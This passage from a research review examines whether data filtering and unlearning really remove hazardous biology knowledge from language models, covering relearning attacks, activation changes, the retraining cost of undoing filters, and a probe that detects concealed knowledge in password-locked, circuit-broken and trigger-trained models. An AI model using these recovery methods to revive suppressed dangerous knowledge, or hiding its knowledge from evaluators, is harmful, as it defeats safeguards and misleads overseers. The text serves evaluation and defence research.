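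The circuit-broken models must already have had the answers in their weights before they were trained on the Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia does contain some biology, but the filtered models were trained on the same articles and learned nothing useful from them.

This contrast makes the test informative because the circuit-broken models act as a positive control: researchers know that the knowledge is present in them. They have the same architecture as the filtered models and the same pretraining apart from the filter. Their recovery shows that the procedure can revive suppressed knowledge in models of this kind. If the filtered models had also contained the knowledge in suppressed form, the same procedure should have revived at least part of it.

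Other researchers have also restored knowledge by training on unrelated text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), two unlearning methods lowered a model's biology scores, and fine-tuning on general web text then returned them to about their original level, usually within 100 training steps. This is probably because unlearning adds a shallow behavior that diverts the model from the answer, and further training on almost anything disrupts that behavior.

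Researchers disagree about which harmless text best revives forgotten knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, found that text closer to the forgotten subject revived more of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, object that the closer texts were also larger datasets, so the models trained on them for more steps. When they equalised the number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even *Lorem Ipsum*, the meaningless filler text designers use, revived about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter did.

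Yoon and colleagues think that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They took a model trained on facts about invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, then tested whether further training would make it give the authors' full names again. In one comparison, training on other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born, did not bring the names back, but training on different authors' names, with questions phrased the same way, did so after a few updates.

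This finding exposes a weakness in the WikiText test. Encyclopedia articles look nothing like exam questions, so suppression tied to the form of the question might survive the test. The format practice partly addresses this weakness, since its 98,764 documents share the form of WMDP but not its subject, the combination that Yoon and colleagues found most effective. The filtered model gained only two points from this practice. But O'Brien and colleagues report the experiment only for the unfiltered and Weak Filter models. There is no proof that the practice would have revealed suppression, because they don't show a circuit-broken model gaining from it.

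Ruling out suppression also doesn't show that a filtered model knows nothing about the target domain. The Weak Filter model scores nine points above chance on the robust subset, and some of that margin may come from virology it learned from documents the filter missed. The WikiText test can't detect this knowledge, because the model already expresses it.

### The puzzle of the activation attacks

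One experiment in *Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with the others. O'Brien and colleagues changed the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a prompt. They searched for a single change that made a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied the same change when the model answered other questions. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose a surprising amount, but their cloze scores did not.

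Thirty-two answers can't supply the facts needed to answer hundreds of other questions, so the rise in multiple-choice scores could suggest that the change made knowledge already in the weights accessible. But that knowledge ought to help in both formats, because both test the same facts.

O'Brien and colleagues guess that the change instead taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A trick such as preferring the longest option works only when the model can compare the options, which it can't do in a cloze test.

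The guess is plausible but unproven. The cloze test is hard enough that a small recovery of knowledge could have gone unnoticed. Researchers could check by applying the same change to the activations and showing the model the options without the question. If accuracy rose just as much, the model would be picking up on cues in the options, whereas a rise that depended on seeing the question would point to knowledge.

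### Training on some facts and testing on others

If a model's score rises after a researcher trains it on the target facts, the training may have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They randomly split the facts a developer wants to remove into two parts, T and V. After applying unlearning to both parts, they train the model on T and test it on V.

The design depends on the facts being independent. One dataset lists twentieth-century events and their years. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If training on the first fact helps a model recall the second, the second must have been in the weights already. This recovery can happen because unlearning tends to hide a whole category of facts at once, so training a model to answer questions about T again also gets it to answer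 questions about V.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One raises the model's loss on the target facts while training it normally on other text. The second, RMU, distorts the model's activations on target text, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. In each experiment, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The researchers measured the result as:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

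The knowledge from pretraining included the years, MMLU subjects and a selection of WMDP questions. Its recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact, so these methods had hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on a test with four options, a model that guessed at random would score about 25% and still have a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which preserves 81% of the original model's margin over chance. The conclusion still holds after this correction, but very low recovery rates need careful interpretation.

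Two control experiments, both using random birthdays for invented people, show how well the method works when the truth is known. For the negative control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V in several attempts was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Luck could account for much of the excess, since this was the best of several scores, and T evidently taught the model little or nothing about V.

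For the positive control, they built a model that certainly held hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%.

The method recovered much less when models had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what an ignorant model would achieve. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. An unlearning method can therefore look better than it is if researchers test it only on facts they have just added. In an earlier version of the experiment, the test did recover the information,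 but some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and correcting this small flaw in the data reversed the result.

The method needs facts that don't imply one another, which are scarce in a real scientific subject. Deeb and Roger had to discard all but 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to get such a set. The method also doesn't work for general skills such as programming, where practice on one problem legitimately helps with the next. It can also miss knowledge, because restoring T might have no effect on V if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model's network.

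O'Brien and colleagues did not run this test on their filtered models, but the released pairs are well suited to it. The unfiltered model would show how much of V a knowledgeable model can answer after training on T. The main risk is that T could improve guessing, since even false biology papers often raised the filtered models' scores. Also scoring V with a cloze test would reduce that risk.

Researchers more often measure how much target text a model needs before its score recovers, but slow recovery does not prove ignorance either. Glarou and Jaggi added suppression during pretraining, which made recovery slower than filtering alone does. Rosati and colleagues changed the recovery speed of the *Deep Ignorance* models by rescaling some weights without changing the models' answers.

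### A lie detector for language models

All the tests so far rely on a model's answers. A more direct approach is to look for the knowledge in the model's activations. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts the Concealed Information Test from criminal investigation. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one.

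In the version for language models, the options of a multiple-choice question take the place of the details. Dingeto records the model's activations at the end of each option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything, he computes the average difference between the activations for the correct option and those for the wrong ones. This gives a direction, w, that represents recognition. For a new question, each option j with activations x_j gets the score:

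r_j = x_j · w

The option with the highest score is the one that the model is taken to recognise, whatever it answers.

Dingeto first instructed eight models to answer falsely. The readout still identified the correct option 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% for questions whose answers the models did not know. It also worked on models trained to hide what they know, identifying the correct option 93% of the time in a model that answers correctly only after a password and 90% of the time in a circuit-broken model.

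Picking the right option is easier than telling whether a wrong answer hides knowledge. Dingeto measures the second task by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a wrong answer that hides knowledge gets a higher suspicion score than one that comes from ignorance. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC from activations | AUC from outputs alone | AUC from both |
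|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the readout ranks an unknown answer above a concealed one 28% of the time. That is too often for the readout to settle any single case, but it is more useful for estimating how common concealment is across a whole test.

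The results after unlearning are weaker evidence of ignorance. When Dingeto applied RMU to a model, recognition on the targeted questions fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. He interprets this as erasure. But Deeb and Roger retrained models treated with RMU and recovered most of the lost accuracy, including in a version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Dingeto also tested a Zephyr-7B model with RMU, probably the same one, where recognition fell from 91% to 46%. If it was the same model, the readout failed to detect knowledge that retraining could bring back.

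The disagreement comes partly from the definition of erasure. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning might. That standard is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, but it is too weak for an open-weight model because deeply suppressed knowledge counts as erased. Deeb and Roger had already warned that simple readouts of activations can miss information stored in the weights.

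Training can also stop the readout from detecting what a model knows. Dingeto trained a model that answered 71% of questions correctly with a trigger. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 34%, about the same as for unknown questions. But the model's accuracy without the trigger was only 11%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and avoiding the correct answer that consistently requires some information about which answer is correct.

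Dingeto did not try the method on models trained without the relevant data. His "unknown" questions are those that a model got wrong at least once as he rotated the options, so the model may partly know some of them. He also acknowledges that the readout can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that a model never had. The *Deep Ignorance* models would provide the missing comparison. A direction computed on one set of questions worked almost as well on others, so researchers could compute it from harmless questions that the filtered model answers correctly and then apply it to WMDP.

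### Scattered activations as a sign of ignorance

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for a different sign of knowledge, in the model's activations. They take a question about Harry Potter together with its answer, then make a copy in which Alex Ryden replaces Harry Potter and Crystal Academy replaces Hogwarts. Subtracting the copy's activations from the original's should cancel the effect of grammar and leave what the model associates with the names. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

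The researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about invented authors whom no model could have read about. The differences varied more for the invented authors in all ten models. A simple classifier using these measures told the two subjects apart without error in nine models it had not trained on. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to 28% per model even if the nine models are independent, and they come from only three model families.

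The size of the effect depends heavily on which layer the researchers examine. On their most sensitive measure, the gap between the two subjects was 21.5 standard deviations at the layer they chose to maximise it. In a separate analysis with fixed layers, the gap was 1.65 standard deviations at 80% of the model's depth and 0.04 at 20%. Using fixed layers is fairer because an auditor would not know in advance which layer shows the gap most clearly.

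A more basic problem with the comparison is that the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world and repeat the same names, while the questions about invented authors come from a set covering 200 people. Replacing 'Harry Potter' in many questions should produce similar differences each time, but replacing many unrelated names might produce scattered ones even in a model that knew every author. The model that Yoon and colleagues used had learned facts about these authors, so testing it would check this. If the differences scatter in that model too, the measure reflects the variety of the questions more than ignorance.

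Peleg and colleagues also examined whether scatter predicts how easily knowledge returns after unlearning. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried four kinds of recovery. The correlations were moderate, about 0.5 in size. Greater scatter went with less recovery from example questions but more from adversarial strings and direct changes to the activations. No measure reliably predicted the result of the fourth test, which is meant to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data. Because the direction of the correlation depended on the attack, a developer couldn't tell from high scatter alone whether unlearned knowledge would be harder to recover.

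The researchers agree that the ideal check would be a model trained from scratch on data that excludes the subject, but they consider such a model too expensive and did not test one. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have already released pairs of filtered and unfiltered models. Until someone tries the two readouts on such pairs, neither has a measured error rate for detecting whether a filtered model is ignorant.

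### Failed elicitation as a lower bound

A successful attempt at elicitation proves that the knowledge is there, provided that the attempt did not supply it. A failed attempt proves much less. Researchers can try only some of the possible methods, so:

best score found ≤ best score that any method could reach

O'Brien and colleagues accept this limit and expect that other attacks could draw more out of their models than theirs did.

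How much a failure should count depends on how often the same method succeeds when the knowledge is present. Suppose that, before a test, there is a 50% chance that a model has hidden knowledge. If the method finds hidden knowledge 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a failure lowers the chance to:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has hidden knowledge. If a method that finds such knowledge only 30% of the time finds none, the chance is still 41%. That makes the circuit-broken models and the half-frozen birthday model valuable, because they give some idea of how often a method succeeds. Several failures are strong evidence that the knowledge is absent only if the methods have different weaknesses. A prompt and a round of fine-tuning are less likely to fail for the same reason than two kinds of prompt are.

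A weak test can also mislead researchers when they compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The filter's effect is the difference between what the two models could do under the best elicitation, but researchers have only a lower bound for each, so the difference they measure can be larger or smaller than the real one. A test overstates how much the filter removed if it draws out most of the unfiltered model's knowledge but little of what remains in the filtered model, and it may understate the effect if it draws out too little from the unfiltered model.

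## The cost of relearning as evidence of removal

Elicitation can fail because researchers didn't try hard enough, so some of them train the filtered model on the subject it missed. They then measure the relearning cost, which is the amount of training the model needs to catch up with the unfiltered model.

The amount of training needed to restore a missing ability has two uses. For an open-weight model it measures protection, since anyone who wants the ability has to do that much training. Researchers also treat it as a sign of how much knowledge the model still has. A model that catches up after a few steps presumably had most of the knowledge already, while one that needs as much training as a model new to the subject presumably had none. A developer who cares only about protection doesn't need to know why restoring the ability takes that much training. But to infer remaining knowledge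 from the amount of training, we also need to know that remaining knowledge determines that amount.

### Threshold, data and unit

How much training a filtered model needs to relearn the removed material depends on the threshold for counting it as relearned. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measure the training needed for the filtered model's cross-entropy loss on medical papers to match the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues track accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. A model can reach one of these thresholds long before the other.

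O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on WMDP's target papers, including those the test questions were based on. These papers make recovery easier than a random set of biology papers would, so a model's resistance to them is stronger evidence of removal than resistance to ordinary text.

Studies then report the cost in tokens, training steps, compute or money. Tokens convert to compute through a standard approximation:

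compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A larger model therefore costs more to retrain on the same text.

Even with all three choices fixed, the result depends on how well the researchers tune the retraining. Rathi and Radford try several learning rates for each model and keep the one that retrains it fastest. Glarou and Jaggi do the same, and their results also vary with the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. With the same filter, their filtered model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens to catch up when they used an optimizer called Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and 0.27 million when they used the more common AdamW.

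### Three measurements

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the target papers for 10,000 steps, going through the papers twice for a total of 305 million tokens. They did this four times per model, twice updating all the parameters and twice training only a small set of added ones. The filtered models stayed below the unfiltered baseline throughout, so 305 million tokens is a lower bound on the training they would need to catch up. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps or fewer had undone the safeguards that developers add after pretraining, so O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant to further training.

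Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that distorts a model's activations on target text. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, while the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many as the unlearned model and the one trained with document filtering only 1.5 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model predicted medical text far worse than any of the filtered models, but its loss fell almost immediately once fine-tuning began.

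Document filtering has a much smaller advantage over unlearning in Rathi and Radford's study than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different unlearning methods and thresholds, which could explain the difference. Rathi and Radford also set their document classifier to balance precision and recall, whereas O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting too much to deleting too little, so Rathi and Radford's filter probably missed more of the target subject.

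Glarou and Jaggi give token counts for the same kind of test. They tried plain filtering, RMU on top of a document filter, and their own method, which adds suppression during pretraining. Every 50 pretraining steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table's models have 1.03 billion parameters. The second column shows how much higher each model's loss on medical papers was than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning.

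| Method | Extra loss before fine-tuning | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.21 nats | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filter, then RMU | 4.05 nats | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Document filter with suppression | 8.04 nats | 2.09 million | 20× |

The model with token filtering needed 0.23 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up. The model with the document filter caught up after about two and a half fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each, or roughly fifty excerpts from medical papers.

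The initial loss predicts the relearning cost poorly. RMU raised the initial loss almost twentyfold but the relearning cost by only half. In a smaller experiment, Glarou and Jaggi changed how the optimizer keeps track of the suppression steps. This raised the extra medical loss from 0.47 to 10.99 nats, but the relearning cost stayed at about 1.6 times that of filtering. Nearly all the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of relearning.

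### Why the figures differ by orders of magnitude

One filtered model resisted relearning through 305 million tokens of further training, while another relearned the filtered material after 0.1 million. The choice of unit changes the size of this gap but doesn't remove it.

| Unit | *Deep Ignorance* run (no full recovery) | Glarou and Jaggi's document filter (loss recovered) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
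| Tokens | 305 million | 0.10 million | 3,000 |
| Steps | 10,000 | 2.5 | 4,000 |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.055% | 0.0005% | 110 |
| Operations | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 20,000 |

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the threshold. Matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers doesn't require much medical knowledge, because a large part of any paper is section headings, citations, statistical phrases and ordinary academic prose. Early in pretraining, language models rely mostly on the frequencies of words and short phrases, and fine-tuning on a new kind of text presumably also starts with these easy patterns.

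The comparison also favours the filtered model, because only that model trains on medical papers before the test. The unfiltered model learned mostly from educational web pages and never fully learned the style of medical papers. The filtered model can therefore close a gap of 0.21 nats by learning that style, without learning any medical facts.

Glarou and Jaggi tested whether the facts return as well. While fine-tuning each model, they separately plotted its loss on medical papers and its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. The next table shows the loss on answers for models with 521 million parameters, before fine-tuning and when their loss on papers matched the unfiltered model's. Losses are in nats above the unfiltered model's.

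| Method | Answer loss before fine-tuning | Answer loss when paper loss matched | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.12 million |
| Token filter | 2.64 | 2.34 | 0.18 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 | 0.16 million |
| Document filter with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 | 1.58 million |

The model with the document filter had fully recovered by the measure based on papers. But on medical questions it was slightly worse than before, and it gave each token of the correct answers only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model typically gave. So style seems to come back first, although the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

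By contrast, the answer loss of the model treated with RMU fell by 3.72 nats after about four steps of fine-tuning and stopped near that of the model pretrained on filtered data without RMU. Four steps can't teach a model that much medicine, so the fine-tuning must have removed the distortion that RMU had added and left the knowledge gap from filtering largely in place.

Some of the failure to recover may be due to the change of format. Training on papers also made the filtered model worse at questions on other subjects, by 0.24 nats in biology and 0.09 in general subjects. The model may have gained a little medical knowledge while getting worse at handling the short-question format, and the two effects would partly cancel.

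The choice of curve also changes which method looks best. At 1,030 million parameters, suppression needed nine times as many tokens as token filtering to match the unfiltered model's loss on papers. But when Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, the two methods ended with similar losses on medical questions. A developer who wants to keep a model from answering questions would overestimate the advantage of suppression by looking only at the loss on papers. Rathi and Radford's comparison with unlearning has the same weakness, because it also counts tokens until the loss on papers recovers.

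### The price of a retraining run

Money is the natural measure of protection, and by that measure a relearning run of 305 million tokens looks less impressive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that the compute for one such run costs about $50, and certainly less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two H200 processors, and the estimate assumes that this covers all four runs, so one full run takes close to 10 processor-hours at $5 each. If a single run took 17 hours, it would cost $170. The lower figure is probably right, because the run's 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations would take about ten hours on one processor at the efficiency that the protein study assumes for its own models. The filters on those models cost at most about $80 to undo.

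However, these sums are the cost of a run, not necessarily of a full recovery. The protein study describes the run as enough to restore the lost performance, but the original study doesn't report a full recovery. The first $50 wasn't enough, and we don't know how much would have been.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that their budget was small in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. But they argue that good data may be harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that a suitable training corpus could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. A corpus of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

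This is a reasonable reply, but the $200,000 is a weak estimate of the obstacle because it includes the cost of writing and checking thousands of exam questions, which retraining a model doesn't require. O'Brien and colleagues also say that the relation between the effort spent on a dataset and its usefulness for fine-tuning is poorly understood. An experiment could measure this relation by fine-tuning on proxy corpora of different quality and recording how much of the filtered knowledge each one restores. Until someone does this, the low price of compute is the only part of the cost that has been quantified.

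A large relative increase in the cost of relearning can still amount to little money. At the same assumed efficiency, training on the 0.10 million tokens that undid Glarou and Jaggi's document filter takes about two seconds on one high-end processor, and training on the 2.09 million that undid suppression takes about forty. Glarou and Jaggi note that all their budgets are small in absolute terms. A twentyfold increase would matter far more if it also applied to the recovery of dangerous skills in a large model, but nobody has tested whether it does.

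No one will pay more to retrain a filtered model than it costs to use an equally capable unfiltered one, so that price also limits how much protection a high relearning cost can provide. If the unfiltered model is already public, the filter adds almost no protection, however expensive the filtered model is to retrain.

### Zero information and fast learning

Rosati and colleagues (October 2026) challenge the other use of relearning cost, as a sign of remaining knowledge. They conclude that a developer could not prove that a model will relearn slowly by proving that it holds no information about the deleted data.

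An ideal filter deletes every dangerous document. If those documents are a random sample independent of the safe ones, and nothing else in training, such as the initial parameters, depends on them, then the finished weights have zero mutual information with the deleted sample. Nobody could then learn anything about those particular documents by studying the model.

The attacker in this argument retrains the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Rosati and colleagues count only these updates. The developer wants a guarantee of the form "a model with this much information needs at least so many updates". But the same outputs and the same information can go with many different arrangements of the parameters, and some arrangements learn faster than others. A guarantee based only on information has to hold for all of them, so:

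guaranteed number of updates ≤ number needed by the fastest arrangement

One of their examples shows how far apart the arrangements can be. Take a model with two parameters, a and b, that receives an input x of either +1 or −1 and outputs a × b × x. The correct answer is x, so the error is:

error = ½ (ab − 1)²

With a step size of 1, one update adds (1 − ab) × b to a and (1 − ab) × a to b. Now compare two versions of the model:

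- With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0. One update changes a to 1 and leaves b at 1, and the model is then perfect.
- With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0. Both changes are 0, so gradient descent never improves the model.

Neither version of the model reveals anything about the correct answer, yet one learns it in a single training step and the other never does. A model that reveals nothing about the answer may therefore have no protection against learning it.

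The result is mathematically sound, but it only rules out a universal guarantee based on information alone. It doesn't imply that filtered language models learn quickly. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering may still slow an attack, and that a proof would also need assumptions about how the model learns.

A model can also hold no information about a deleted sample and still know about its subject. If a filter deletes one article on a virus and an independent article with the same facts survives, the model can learn the facts from the second article. The guarantee therefore fails even when its ideal conditions hold. A real filter won't meet those conditions anyway, because safe and dangerous documents in real corpora often discuss the same research and so aren't independent.

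### Rescaling the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the unfiltered and Strong Filter models from *Deep Ignorance*. These models calculate how much attention to give each earlier word by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves the products, and therefore the model's answers, unchanged. But it changes the sizes of the parameters, so a fine-tuning step of a given size has a different effect.

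The researchers applied such a rescaling to speed up the filtered model and slow down the unfiltered one. They trained each version on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, in 293 updates, and kept 100 other questions for testing. They logged accuracy every 25 updates. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the third column, which gives medians.

| Model | Parameters | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
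|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rescaled to slow learning | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong Filter | Original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong Filter | Rescaled to speed learning | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the original unfiltered model. The slowed unfiltered model learned them more slowly than the filtered model did either before or after rescaling. Neither rescaling changed what the models knew. Their ranking by learning speed depended on how their parameters were arranged, as the theory predicts can happen.

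Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of this arrangement. I think this conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Their experiment trained on exam questions for 293 updates, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000 steps. It also used one fixed learning rate for all four versions. A real attacker would adjust the learning rate for each model, as Rathi and Radford did, and this might undo much of the artificial slowdown.

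The slowed model's score on held-out questions supports this doubt. The unfiltered model gets 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions without fine-tuning, and rescaling doesn't change its answers. After fine-tuning, the slowed model got 42.7% on questions it hadn't practised, so the training probably made it worse. That looks more like a badly tuned attack than a model that is hard to retrain.

The held-out scores are also consistent with filtering having some effect. Even after rescaling, the filtered model scored six points below the original unfiltered one. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the true difference could be zero or larger than six points. Some of the filtered model's improvement may also come from learning cues in the answer options, since the researchers used all of WMDP's biology questions. Repeating the test with the cloze questions would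 show how much.

Despite these problems, the experiment shows that a change that takes little compute and doesn't affect a model's answers can alter its relearning speed by more than the filter did. The original filtered and unfiltered models differed by only 25 updates, the smallest difference the experiment could detect.

### Slow learners that know more

Relearning speed can be a misleading measure of how much knowledge remains in a model. Rosati and colleagues trained a small model, BERT-Tiny, to sort news articles by topic, then scrubbed its ability to recognise two of the topics. The scrubbed model needed an average of 252 updates to relearn them, while a copy that had never had the topic training needed only 75. If relearning speed measured remaining knowledge, the scrubbed model should have been at least as fast as the copy.

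The two models weren't perfectly matched, because the untrained copy was also much worse at the other topics. But the researchers also compared the scrubbed model with a rescaled version of itself that gave exactly the same answers. Rescaling cut the relearning time from 280 updates to 25, though they ran this test with a single random seed.

Suppression during pretraining raises the same difficulty. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models trained on the same filtered corpus as the plain filtered ones and were also exposed to medical documents during the suppression steps, yet they took up to twenty times as many tokens to catch up. A filtered model also seemed slightly slower to learn real biology after O'Brien and colleagues added false biology papers to its training data, although the false papers had removed nothing from its weights.

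The order of training also affects how quickly a model relearns a task. In a language model with 160 million parameters, Rosati and colleagues kept the amount of training on a target task fixed and varied only when it took place. The model tended to relearn the task faster when the original training on it came late, with less unrelated text afterwards.

Relearning cost is still useful for judging protection, but the relevant figure is for the most efficient method an attacker could find. A study should therefore report its optimizer and how widely it searched for a faster attack, and should try rescaled versions of the model. Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts is a better guide to how much knowledge remains than relearning speed.

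## What a filtered model can still infer or look up

Ignorance and relearning cost both concern the knowledge stored in a model's weights, which the model can recall unaided. Users care about all the answers the model can reach. This reachable knowledge also includes what the model can infer from its stored knowledge and what it can read in material someone gives it. A filter acts directly only on stored knowledge.

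A target fact can reach a filtered model in three ways. The filter may miss a text that states the fact, the model may infer it from other texts that the filter correctly kept, or a user or search tool may supply it while the model is in use. A more accurate classifier helps only with the first.

### Text the filter missed

Roland and colleagues measured how well a filter works when it misses half of its target. They trained 400-million-parameter models on general text plus a small share of text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They hid half of the labels, so the filter deleted the labelled half of the target text and kept the rest as general text. The filtered model's compute ratio on the target domains was 0.85, meaning that the unfiltered model matched its loss after 85% of training.

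The paper shows the matching figure for a filter with every label only in a chart, but a close substitute is available. Roland and colleagues also trained models on general text alone and then added each target domain through a removable adapter. With its adapter removed, such a model is nearly equivalent to a filtered one. At 200 million parameters and with every label, its compute ratio on the target domains was 0.61. At 400 million parameters and with half the labels missing, the method's ratio was 0.85, the same as the filter's. Deleting half of the target text therefore seems to have only about 38% of the effect of deleting all of it ((1 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.61)). This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different model sizes and the 0.61 comes from a single run.

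The missed text also reduced the collateral loss. The compute ratio on general text was 0.99 with half the labels and 0.92 with all of them, probably because papers on virology or security also help a model with other topics.

One reason for the weak effect of a half-complete filter is that many facts appear in more than one document. If a filter has recall r, a fact appears in k documents, and the filter misses documents independently, then:

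chance that at least one document survives = 1 − r^k

| Recall | Fact in 1 document | Fact in 5 documents | Fact in 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 98% | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% on labelled papers, so it would probably catch every paper containing a fact that appears in only a handful, but would miss on average one paper if the fact appears in fifty. The model might not learn the fact from that one paper, since models often need to see a fact many times. But a classifier that misses one lecture transcript will probably miss others like it, so a fact that people mostly explain in lectures could survive in most of its copies. Developers could check for this by reporting recall separately for each kind of document and each part of the subject.

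The missing labels did much less harm to the method that Roland and colleagues propose. This method adds a small module to the network for each target domain, directs most of what the model learns from labelled text into the matching module, and deletes the modules after training. When a label is missing, every part of the network learns from the text. Even so, after deletion the compute ratio was 0.60 on the target domains and 0.96 on general text. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, further virology text changes mostly that module, with or without a label. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but the result suggests that missed text does more harm to methods that only remove text from the training data.

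### Wrong labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford studied label errors by randomly reversing a share of their best token classifier's decisions, which let some medical tokens back in and removed some harmless ones. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and reversing one decision in ten raises that to about 19%. The first few added errors sharply reduced the compute slowdown on medical text, and later ones had less and less effect. Random errors may be especially damaging to the filter because they return a little text on every part of the subject.

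A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that more text is filtered out. Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking. More aggressive filters made the models worse at everything, but as the models grew, these filters gave a better combination of high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn most harmless abilities from what is left. This works less well for a small adjacent subject, because the filter may leave too little text about it. A slightly lower threshold also doesn't help with a dangerous passage that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

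Better classifiers may also be possible without better labels. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier, used it to label new text, and trained a stronger classifier on those imperfect labels. The second classifier outperformed the first when the labels applied to single tokens, but did worse when they applied to whole documents. This favours token filtering for subjects such as weapons, where reliable labels are scarce.

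Even perfect labels would mark text about a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a sentence of French, and its developers could get it to produce basic French. A filter that removed French documents would have kept those documents. Rathi and Radford suggest estimating how much each passage improves the dangerous ability and using those estimates to decide which passages to delete, but they did not try it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge.

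Harmful data that the filter missed may not explain everything a filtered model can do. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that 23.1% of an image generator's outputs were unsafe, although its training data consisted of web images that had passed a safety filter. The researchers reject the idea that unsafe images missed by the filter explain this result. If they are right, the model may have combined harmless elements into unsafe pictures, and a language model might combine facts in a similar way.

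### How a deleted fact can follow from two that remain

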